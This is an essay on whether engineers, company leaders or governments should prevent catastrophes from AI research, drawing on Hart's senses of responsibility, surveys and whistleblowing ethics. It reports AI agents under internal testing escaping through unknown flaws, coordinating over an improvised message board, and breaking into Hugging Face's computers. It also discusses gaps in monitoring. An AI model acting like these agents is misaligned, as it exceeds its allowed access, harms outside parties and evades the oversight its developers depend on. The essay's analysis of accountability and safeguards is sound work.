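# Who should be responsible for preventing catastrophe from AI research: engineers, company leaders or governments

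## What it means to be responsible for preventing a catastrophe

AI research is the design, training and testing of artificial intelligence systems, and it can do harm before anyone outside the laboratory uses them. In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing internally got onto the internet and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No employee had directed the attack, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, and people soon asked who was to blame.

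The immediate damage was limited, but Booth (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Later models will also be more capable. A catastrophe from AI research is very large harm that arises while a company is training a system, testing it or using it in-house, before or apart from any public release. Three groups could be responsible for preventing one. Engineers, including researchers, do the technical work but have no authority over the organisation. Company leaders, meaning the executives and the board, decide schedules, budgets, staffing and releases. Governments are outside the company and can make rules for both groups.

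### Harm before release

Release risk is the familiar kind, in which a customer uses a company's chatbot to plan a crime and people argue about whether the company should have put it on the market. The company can avoid this risk by keeping the product back. Research risk starts before any decision about release. A capable system can act on whatever computers it can reach from the day someone first runs it, and a thief can copy it or an employee misuse it long before it goes on sale. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company never meant to release the model chiefly behind the Hugging Face break-in. Rules about releases would therefore not have prevented the break-in.

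Research also tends to run with fewer protections than the finished product has. Some of this is deliberate. OpenAI left some safeguards off when it measured how well its models could exploit flaws in software, because it wanted to work out what safeguards the public versions would need. Testing for a safer release can therefore make the research itself more dangerous. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack the infrastructure around the test could fall more than a hundredfold. Some of it also seems to have been neglect, since an OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents working on its internal coding platform, while models under evaluation ran on a separate system with no monitoring by default.

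The law had a similar gap. Booth reported in July 2026 that no law governed the security of AI systems used inside a company. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents, but only those that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily.

### Who decides what

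An engineer at a large AI company writes training code, builds test environments, starts runs and reads the results. A team lead chooses which experiments to run and how much computing power each one gets. Executives set the schedule and the budget, hire and fire staff, and decide how much risk the company will accept. The board appoints and can remove the chief executive. Outside the company, legislators write the law, regulators inspect where the law allows it, and courts hear cases after something has gone wrong.

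The power to stop an experiment can be split between these levels. After the July events, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. This suggests that the old rules had left some doubt. For the most severe alerts, the company now expects the researchers and security engineers on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. So engineers can have the power to stop an activity if leadership gives it to them. But no engineer on call could have decided to halt a whole line of work, as OpenAI did that summer when it put its largest planned training run on hold, with significant cost and delay to its research.

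### The drunken captain

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and much of the disagreement over AI accidents comes from switching between them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to distinguish four senses of the word in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). Karin Boxer examines the story in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*.

Hart used the story of a sea captain to distinguish four senses of "responsible". The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew because that was his job, which Hart called role-responsibility. On his last voyage he got drunk every night and caused the loss of the ship, so he was causally responsible for it. The captain always said that the winter storms were responsible, which is also the causal sense, since storms and faulty parts can cause things just as people can. Some thought him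 insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions because he could understand and control what he was doing. Hart called this capacity-responsibility. A criminal court held him responsible for his negligence, a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. Hart called these three liability-responsibility because each means that other people may rightly punish him, make him pay or blame him.

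Prevention depends mostly on responsibility in the role sense. Hart thought a role's responsibilities were its larger duties, the ones that need care over a long time. A soldier ordered to pick up a piece of rubbish has a duty to do it, but nobody would call it one of his responsibilities. The role doesn't have to be a formal post. If two friends on a mountain agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each is responsible for his share. Boxer extends Hart's idea by arguing that being a moral agent is itself a role, so every normal adult has a standing responsibility to see that his or her own actions are morally acceptable. If she is right, engineers can't disclaim responsibility for safety just because it is in someone else's job description.

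The legal scholar Peter Cane argues in *Role Responsibility* (2016) that the responsibility of public office rests on authority and power, not on the mental and physical capacities of whoever holds the office. Cane is writing about public institutions, but his argument extends fairly easily to a chief executive, who answers for what others did because he or she had authority over them. This reasoning gives more of the duty to those with more power, which is compatible with Boxer's reasoning that gives some of it to everyone in the organization. A sensible view probably needs both.

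Hart's distinctions also help with the dispute over the break-in. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to describing agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step approval) as "rogue". They argue that a model's behaviour results from human decisions, and that investigators who begin with that behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. In Hart's terms, the agents were causally responsible for the break-in, much as the storms might have been for the shipwreck, but this does not determine who is liable.

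This much seems right. Their further claim, that there is no evidence these agents were uncontrollable, is harder to judge. OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. But OpenAI also found that the monitoring it has since added would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The argument for holding the company responsible does not depend on this claim, because, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* put it, laboratories can be responsible for the behaviour of models they do not fully control.

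### Duty beforehand and blame afterwards

A captain's duty to keep the ship safe begins before the voyage, and he is judged on it afterward. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* calls these prospective and retrospective responsibility. Prospective responsibility is a duty to see to it that something does or does not happen. People usually blame the captain because he neglected his duty. But someone who failed in a duty may have a good excuse, and someone with no special duty may be to blame for causing the harm through carelessness.

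Accountability, a different sense of responsibility, means having to explain one's actions to someone who can impose consequences. A captain who loses his ship in a freak storm must still appear before an inquiry, even if it then clears him.

For catastrophes, the duty to prevent them matters most. No court can undo very large harm, and in the worst cases there might be nobody left to judge who was responsible. Blame and punishment are useful here mainly because people who expect them take more care.

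Moral and legal responsibility also differ. Liability means being legally bound to pay or be punished for a harm, and a person can owe money without deserving blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a customer who slips in a shop and breaks a vase. She could hardly have avoided it except by staying out of the shop, yet most people think she owes the owner something. Under strict liability, courts hold a person responsible for certain harms even if that person could have done nothing to prevent them. The legal philosopher Michael Moore wants the law to follow moral blame, so he has to regard all strict liability as illegitimate. Arthur Ripstein, another legal philosopher, argues instead that everything people do puts others at some risk, and that when harm results, either the victim or the person who created the risk has to bear the loss.

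Ripstein's reasoning fits AI research fairly well. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's experiment and got nothing out of it. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September 2026, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct, as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. In principle, a court could accept that claim without finding that any particular engineer or manager had behaved badly. Conversely, an engineer who keeps quiet about a danger may do something seriously wrong without breaking any law.

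### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame for an action only if they knew well enough what they were doing and had control over it. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) traces both conditions to Aristotle. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a button, thinking it is a light switch, but it starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. John's ignorance excuses him unless it was his own fault, for example because he worked there and had thrown away the instructions unread, or because he had ignored a warning sign above the button.

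Suppose an engineer builds a tool that lets copies of a model pass files to one another. The tool is harmless by itself, but a second team trains a far more capable model, a third switches off the monitoring for a test, and during the test the copies use her tool to plan a break-in. She helped to cause this, though she did not know it would happen. Philosophers disagree about how exact her foresight must have been for her to be blamed. Some think she must have had this kind of harm in mind. Others require only that she believed someone might come to harm, and a common standard is whether she could reasonably have foreseen it. On the strict view she is blameless. On the looser ones it depends on what engineers in her position generally know about models misusing their tools, which changes from year to year.

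She also had little control. She could have refused to write the tool, but a colleague would probably have written it the week after, and she had no say over another team's test. So she deserves little or no blame. But everyone else on the project may have a similar excuse, which ethicists call the problem of many hands.

An engineer's responsibility changes if she reads the records of a run and notices copies of the model exchanging messages that nobody asked for. She can now at least raise the alarm, so she is to blame if she says nothing. If she tells her team lead and he keeps the test going, most of the blame moves to him, because he knows about the messages and can stop the test. He might instead threaten to dismiss her unless she drops the subject. Aristotle held that people can be to blame for what they do under threat, though less than if nobody had threatened them, and that seems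 about right for her too.

In a large organisation, the people who know about a danger can easily be different from the people with the power to stop the work. By OpenAI's own account, an internal team noticed in late May 2026 that agents were using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. The team did not stop the work. The leaders who handled a security alarm in early July had the power to stop it but did not know about the board, and the tests resumed. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the same events less charitably, as a series of warnings after which someone at the company let the work continue each time.

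The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that ignorance nearly always excuses people, including company leaders. In his view, people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if they are to blame for being ignorant, and they are to blame for that only if they earlier did something they knew at the time was wrong, such as skipping a check they knew they ought to make. Few people ever do this, so few would be to blame for much. Critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that anyone could then escape blame by taking care not to think about what they were doing. This reply is strong in the case of companies, because leaders design the channels through which bad news reaches them. Executives who built poor channels should not escape blame just because the bad news never reached them.

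Van de Poel and Sand, who write on the ethics of technology, raise the more difficult case of risks that nobody could have discovered before they caused harm. Blaming anyone for such risks seems unfair. But they note that different kinds of responsibility may require different kinds of control, and a duty to look for unknown dangers, or to pay for the resulting damage, may well remain even when blame is unfair.

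### Four questions for each candidate

Knowledge and control are conditions for blaming someone after a catastrophe. The same conditions can help identify who is in a position to prevent one, by asking whether engineers, company leaders or governments know of the danger and can stop the work.

Someone who knows of a danger and could stop the work may still prefer to carry on. So one must also ask whether a candidate for responsibility has a reason to stop, and whether anyone can hold it accountable afterwards. Accountability can supply that reason, since the prospect of an inquiry, a lawsuit or a lost election gives people a reason to stop when they might otherwise have none.

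No candidate obviously does well on all four of knowledge, motive, power and accountability. Engineers may be the first to see that something is wrong, and they presumably do not want to die of their own work, but most of them can stop very little. A chief executive can stop nearly everything but hears of trouble second-hand, and stopping costs the company money. Governments can compel both engineers and executives and have to answer to voters, but much of what they know is what the companies choose to tell them. People dispute each of these initial assessments.

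Engineers, company leaders and governments can all be responsible at once. A sailor who sees water in the hold must report it. The captain must then head for port, the owner must not order the captain to sail an unsound ship, and the state must inspect ships before they leave. None of the four is excused because the others also had duties, and giving the state more responsibility does not leave the captain with less. People who answer "the engineers" or "the government" usually accept that the others have duties too. They disagree about who should have to act first, who should have the final say when an engineer wants to stop and an executive wants to continue, and whose failure the others could correct in time.

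## Whom experts, AI researchers and the public hold responsible

In several surveys, pollsters have asked people to choose between engineers, companies and governments, or between similar groups. The results look more contradictory than they are, because some pollsters asked whom to blame for an accident while others asked whose job it is to keep AI safe.

### Blame after an accident

The poll most relevant to research accidents came from YouGov, a British polling company, in August 2026. News outlets had reported that AI systems got onto the internet and into other organisations' computers during internal testing, and YouGov asked Britons who bore the most responsibility for incidents like this. A majority (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose individual researchers or engineers, 8% chose government or regulators, and 7% chose the company whose computers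 the AI broke into. Another 14% didn't know.

Engineers came second, but a long way behind. Among over-65s, 21% blamed the engineers most, compared with 10 to 14% in the other age groups. The share blaming the company was about the same in every age group.

These figures are weaker evidence about engineers than they seem. Each person could name only one party as most responsible, so someone who thought the engineers were seriously at fault, but the company more so, would have been counted only as blaming the company. "The company" also includes both the executive who set the schedule and the engineer who ran the test, and some people may have meant only the organisation itself, which a court can fine. The 56% therefore doesn't measure how many Britons blame company leaders.

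YouGov also asked what rules should be in place. Making companies legally liable for damage caused by their AI had 64% support, stricter government regulation of testing had 61%, independent audits before deployment had 42%, and self-regulation with voluntary codes had 24%. None of the four measures was aimed at individual engineers. Few people blamed the government most, but most wanted it to regulate testing more strictly. These views are consistent, because a government that did little to cause one accident may still have a duty to prevent the next. The audits would probably have done less than people hoped, because an audit before deployment can come too late to prevent an accident during research.

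### Whose job it is to keep AI safe

Many more people name regulators when the question is about duty. In the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's survey *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), people in Britain chose up to two of seven groups as "most responsible for ensuring AI is used safely". An independent regulator was the most common choice, at 41%. The research institute NatCen reported that in a later round of the survey, 58% wanted an independent regulator to do this.

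Age made a large difference in the 2023 results. Among people aged 18 to 24, 43% chose the companies developing the technology, compared with 17% of people over 55. Yet in the YouGov poll, older people blamed the company for an accident about as often as younger people did. The polls were three years apart and offered different choices, so the comparison is limited. But the two results are compatible, because someone who distrusts companies has reason both to give the job to somebody else and to blame the company when things go wrong.

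Americans also tend to prefer that government, rather than companies, take the lead on AI safety. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters, 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. Respondents also preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%. Majorities supported federal oversight in all eight questions about it, from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. I would discount the 78% somewhat, since the "no regulation" option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which few people are likely to want.

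People can reasonably want the government in charge without trusting it to do the job well. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten also lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Presumably many Americans want the government to take charge even though they expect it to do badly.

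The AI Policy Institute came closest to asking what engineers should do when it asked about legal protection for AI company employees who report dangers. Among Democrats, 68% supported it, as did 70% of Republicans. This suggests that people want engineers to be able to report dangers, but it doesn't show whether they think engineers have a duty to do so.

### How experts rated companies and governments

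*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of risk, and the experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

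The study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation (how far an actor should take the lead in dealing with the risk), capability (having the skills and resources to do so) and causal influence (how far the actor contributes to the harm). Developers of general-purpose AI, such as the companies behind the large chatbots, had median scores of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks. "Governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) had the same medians on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

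Experts held governments and companies about equally responsible, whereas Britons in the YouGov poll blamed the company seven times as often as the government. Much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were asked. An expert could give both a 5, while YouGov's respondents had to choose. A government can also have a strong obligation to prevent a harm it did little to cause. One expert thought governance actors had extreme responsibility, "even more than private companies", because protecting the public ultimately falls to them. Others held developers most responsible because they make the design decisions.

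A single score for three things is hard to interpret. One expert might give a government a 4 because it ought to act, despite thinking it lacks the skills, and another might give it a 4 because it has the power to act. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate who could act from who should. This distinction matters for deciding who should prevent a catastrophe, because giving someone the duty is not much use if they can't stop the work. The definition also leaves out whether an actor knows of the danger and whether anyone can hold it to account.

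A bigger gap in the study is that individual engineers were not among its seven actors, which were general-purpose developers, specialised developers, companies that deploy AI, infrastructure providers, governance actors, users and affected members of the public. An expert who thought that engineers had the main duty could only have expressed this by giving developers a high score, so the high scores for developers are not evidence that experts would absolve engineers. The omission is a little surprising, since Saeri and colleagues name engineers, alongside manufacturers and regulators, as primarily responsible for prevention in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

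The options a survey offers can change its results a lot. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban, but only 38% did when the alternative was allowing them with safety rules. The Delphi list did not include engineers, and nobody knows how adding them would have changed the scores.

The panel was also not a cross-section of the people involved. Only nine experts said they worked at a frontier AI company (one that builds the most advanced systems), compared with 102 at universities. According to the Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, AI experts at universities are much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence in companies' responsible use of AI. More company employees on the panel might have changed the scores, but it is hard to guess how,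 because people who trust their employer to act responsibly may still assign it responsibility for preventing harm.

Saeri and colleagues don't conclude from the scores that developers can be left unsupervised, because a company that slows down for safety pays the cost itself while most of the benefit goes to others. They think regulation, liability or compulsory insurance could correct this, but warn that competition may tempt companies to lobby for weaker rules, in which case the two actors with the highest scores could fail together.

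### What researchers say about their own responsibility

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that was emailed to almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers. The survey ran in June and July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 replies. Two thirds of respondents agreed that "the people who create AI systems should be held responsible" for the systems' real-world impacts. This surprised the team because developers of earlier technologies had found it easy to pass responsibility to users.

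The researchers could have taken "the people who create AI systems" to mean the engineers, the chief executive or everyone at the company. Since 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, many may have been assigning responsibility to someone else. They were probably not thinking much about laboratory accidents. When asked what worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, which means keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human control. Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

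*Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that researchers and the public give different answers on whose job it is to make sure that people use AI safely. The public's answers probably come from the 2023 British survey in which an independent regulator came first, since the team took some of its questions from that survey. Many researchers assigned responsibility to "the people who create AI systems", so the disagreement doesn't show that researchers refuse it. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample from one, although the team found no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and those elsewhere.

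O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour" in which researchers are responsible for the research itself and everyone else is responsible for how the results are used. This division would make researchers responsible for accidents during research, though critics of the AI industry may still find it too convenient for them. The 2025 report also found that researchers want the public involved in the later stages rather than the early ones. If they would rather keep the public out of the early stages, they can hardly expect the public to take responsibility for what goes wrong there.

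In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked more directly about catastrophe. Of the 111 AI experts he surveyed, about two thirds of them academics, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (77% in the detailed results). This doesn't show that they hold engineers responsible, because a person can be concerned about a danger without being responsible for preventing it.

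The statement presumably implies that researchers should learn about the danger, but not that they should report anything, refuse any work or stop any experiment. Agreeing with it seems to have required little commitment. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name. How much a concerned engineer can actually do is a separate question, better answered by studies of practitioners' power to act than by opinion surveys.

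### Why a survey can't settle the question

GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, warns that poll results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they sample and when they ask. The response rate was 7.6% in the University College London survey and 10% in Field's, and people who care about the subject were probably more likely to reply. A better survey could offer engineers, executives, boards and governments as separate choices, and ask separately who caused an accident, who could have stopped it and who should prevent the next one.

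Even a perfect survey couldn't settle who should be responsible. Saeri and colleagues say of their own results that disagreement over responsibility is "largely normative". Whether a company that supplies computing power should answer for what other people's AI agents do with it depends on how much weight one gives to distant causes, which more data can't determine. Even if 90% of Britons said that engineers were never to blame, an engineer who noticed a dangerous experiment and kept quiet would still have to justify her silence.

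Opinion matters in some ways. Legislators need to know which rules voters would accept, so evidence of support for liability and for regulating testing is useful to them. Experts may also know better than most people which organisations have the skills to control a risk, which is partly a factual matter. Shared expectations can also create responsibilities. If the public, the company and its engineers all expect the engineers to report dangers, reporting them becomes part of the job, even if nobody has written it down. But the engineers have to know of the expectation and be able to meet it, and a poll of the general public can't show either.

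## What can be asked of an individual engineer

An engineer who thinks her laboratory's work is dangerous can do four things. She can take care in her own work, for instance by checking that a test environment is cut off from the internet before she starts a run. She can refuse a particular task but stay in her job. She can blow the whistle by warning someone inside or outside the company who has the power to act. Or she can resign, with or without telling the public why.

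Hardly anyone disputes that engineers must be careful, which takes a little time. People disagree about when engineers must refuse, warn or resign. An engineer who warns the public may lose her job and find it hard to get another.

### What the professional codes require

The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement and this endangers life or property, she must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If her employer insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards, she must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. The code also requires her to be a faithful agent of her employer and to keep its information confidential, unless the law or the code authorises or requires her to disclose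 it.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose members do work closer to AI research, is more cautious about whistleblowing. Its 2018 code requires computing professionals to report signs of risks that might result in harm. If their leaders don't act, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but the ACM adds that misguided reports can themselves be harmful. Another rule in the code seems especially relevant to AI. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, people must keep reassessing them as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. This rule is about deployment, so research accidents fall only under the general duties to avoid harm and report risks.

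Neither code has much force in an AI laboratory. American states license engineers and can revoke their licences, but many states exempt engineers who work in industry, and nobody needs a licence to train an AI model. The ACM can expel a member, but expulsion doesn't stop the member from working. The codes are still evidence of what engineers have thought it reasonable to ask of one another, including warning outsiders when an employer won't listen.

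### When a warning becomes a duty

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known test for whistleblowing in *Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations* (1981). He was writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind, and he wanted to know whether Ford's engineers should have gone public. In his view an employee is permitted to go public if:

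- the company's product or policy threatens serious harm to the public;
- she has reported the danger to her immediate superior; and
- her superior has done nothing effective, and she has tried every other channel inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

She is required to go public only if, in addition:

- she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer; and
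- she has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and that the chance of success is worth the risk to herself.

De George thought that morality doesn't require engineers to be heroes, and his test seldom requires them to go public.

De George's test needs some adjustment for AI research. Ford sold the Pinto for years, so an engineer had time to work her way up to the board. An AI experiment can go wrong over a weekend, so it seems reasonable to ask only that she try the channels that could work in time. The test also requires evidence that would convince an impartial observer. An engineer who has records of agents exchanging messages nobody asked for could show such an observer that the experiment is unsafe. She can't document in the same way that a future system will escape human control, because well-informed people disagree about it. The test could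 therefore require her to warn about a particular experiment, but rarely about human extinction.

Michael Davis, who also writes on engineering ethics, objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that the test doesn't fit real whistleblowers. They usually suffer badly for speaking out, which is odd if they are only doing what minimal decency requires. Some, like the engineer who testified about the Challenger space shuttle after it had exploded, reveal wrongs that threaten no further harm. And whistleblowers have seldom had good reason to expect success, so the test would have required almost none of them to speak.

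Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. On his account, someone must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, and she believes both that the organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks out. Both beliefs must be justified and true, but the duty doesn't depend on her chance of success.

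Davis's account suits AI engineers better than De George's test in one way, since they can hardly know in advance whether a public warning will work. It also explains why quietly resigning may not be enough, because the company will go on using the code that an engineer who resigns has written. But it gives no duty to an engineer who finds a danger in another team's records and did nothing to create it, though she surely ought to tell someone. It also requires that the company be doing serious wrong, and people disagree about whether AI companies are. De George's test is more useful when an engineer discovers a danger she had no part in, and Davis's when she is helping to create it.

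### The argument for individual duty

People who think that engineers should be the ones to prevent a catastrophe usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. Engineers are the first to see that a piece of research is dangerous.
2. The research can't continue without their labour.
3. Being told to do the work doesn't excuse them for doing it.
4. People who see a grave danger, whose labour is needed to create it, and who have no excuse must warn others and, if nothing changes, stop contributing.

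It follows that engineers must warn of dangerous research and, if nothing changes, stop doing it.

Premise 1 is true of many particular faults. An internal team at OpenAI noticed in May 2026 that agents were using an improvised message board. But Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, detected and contained it days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Engineers can also misread what they see. A 2020 study found that data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand and explained away suspicious behaviour by their models. Engineers also don't seem more alert to the wider danger than their bosses. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, has written that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are.

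Premise 2 is true of engineers as a group but false of nearly every individual engineer, and it may become less true of the group. In June 2026, as Nolan also reported, Anthropic argued in published research that its AI, Claude, wrote most of the company's new code. As AI systems do more of the work, a walkout by engineers would slow it less, so if engineers ever intend to use this power, they have a reason to do so soon.

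Premise 3 is supported by the United Nations' International Law Commission, which wrote after the Nuremberg trials that superior orders don't relieve a person of responsibility "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". Most AI researchers have such a choice, because they are well paid and other employers want them, though it is harder for someone whose visa depends on her job. But the Nuremberg defendants were accused of crimes, and few tasks in an AI laboratory are plainly wrong when a manager assigns them. For example, testing whether a model can break into computers is a normal part of safety work. So an engineer's orders don't excuse her, but she may still be excused if she didn't know of the danger or couldn't control it.

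Premise 4 is the weakest. An engineer who improves the monitoring of a dangerous model also contributes to the research, and it would be perverse to require her to stop. The premise also leaves out what an engineer might lose by stopping. It seems more sensible to let the duty grow with what she knows and what her action could achieve, and shrink with what she would have to sacrifice. On that view, every engineer must take care and report dangers inside the company, since both require little sacrifice and she may be the only one who has seen the danger. She must refuse a task when she has good reason to think it could seriously hurt people. She would have to warn the public or resign only in much rarer cases.

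### "Someone else will do it"

Many engineers would reply that refusing is pointless because the company would give the work to someone else. This is largely true. Suppose one of a project's 500 researchers resigns and the company needs three months to replace her. The project loses one two-thousandth of its yearly labour, or about four hours of progress. Her replacement may also be less careful.

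The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who badly needs a job, is offered one at a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. George should accept if only the results matter. Williams thought this reasoning neglected a person's special responsibility for what he does himself, as opposed to what others will do if he doesn't.

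Derek Parfit argued instead in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, but who together cause agony. The example isn't a perfect match for AI research, because a torturer who stops reduces the pain very slightly, while an engineer who quits may not reduce the risk at all if someone else takes their place.

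If being replaceable were a complete excuse, it would excuse the staff of any evil project with enough applicants. The argument also weakens the case for staying to make the research safer, since the company could replace the engineers who stay for that reason too.

I think the reply that an engineer who resigns will be replaced refutes only the claim that a single resignation is likely to prevent a catastrophe. It doesn't excuse careless work. It doesn't excuse silence either, because her replacement won't know what she saw, and she can't rely on anyone else to give her warning.

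### Physicists and biologists who objected

Joseph Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to go home. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reasons for leaving. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that many others stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work and meant to discuss its use only after the test, while some stayed because they feared for their careers.

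Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project had no visible effect on the bomb, which the project tested in July 1945. He had resigned without warning anyone, so he couldn't have persuaded others to follow. His influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, which he helped found. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for that work.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, chose to stay and warn the government. The Franck Report argued that the United States should not drop the bomb on Japan without warning. The scientists proposed demonstrating it first in a desert or on a barren island, and predicted that a surprise attack would start an arms race. Franck took the report to Washington but didn't get to see the Secretary of War. A few days later a panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer,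 advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The bombing went ahead in August. The report was well argued and came in time, but the scientists depended entirely on officials who were free to ignore it.

Biologists had more success thirty years later, when they acted together. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) describes how Paul Berg and other scientists asked their colleagues to put off some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, although no one had been harmed and nobody knew whether the experiments were dangerous. As far as anyone can tell, everyone complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced safety guidelines in 1975. The guidelines became the basis for much of the later regulation.

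Asilomar is a counterexample to "someone else will do it", because for a while nobody else did. But Berg asked for a short delay in a small field, and AI companies have far more money at stake than most geneticists had in 1974. About 150 molecular biologists and only one bioethicist attended the conference, which left biological warfare off its agenda. Sundaram notes that this raises the question of whether the scientists were partly trying to prevent stricter rules from outside.

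### What practitioners say they can do

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on engineers' power inside companies. It reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. "Responsible AI" here includes work such as testing for bias, protecting privacy and making models' decisions easier to explain. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development.

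Practitioners described understaffed teams and deadlines that allowed only superficial checks. People who argued for safety or fairness work often met resistance from leadership when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some burned out, and others moved to projects with better resources. In more than 120 studies, even people assigned to such work often lacked the expertise to do it well. An engineer may therefore miss a problem, or notice it but not get the time to investigate.

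Before 2023 the work often depended on individual advocates, and some companies told their staff to respond to public calamities instead of looking for harmful biases. Since then many companies have created dedicated jobs and regular procedures for it. Practitioners also persuaded their bosses with arguments such as the risk of breaking present or future regulations, so engineers can apparently get more done at a company when a government is making rules for it.

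In *It's about Power*, Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns. Even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns because of their employers' incentives or their own insecure position.

This evidence is limited because most of the studies in the review asked people to describe their own experience, and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies were also mainly about fairness, privacy and explanation, not about systems escaping a laboratory. A sought-after researcher at a leading AI company may have more influence than a data scientist at a bank, but she may also meet more resistance, because stopping a large training run costs far more than testing for bias. Deng and colleagues report that some researchers want practitioners to have routes for raising concerns outside the company, but that nobody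 has settled how to support them.

### Two open letters

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had put his OpenAI shares at risk by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using such agreements to silence concerns about risk, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies to let staff report dangers anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed. According to The Hill, they considered ordinary whistleblower protection insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

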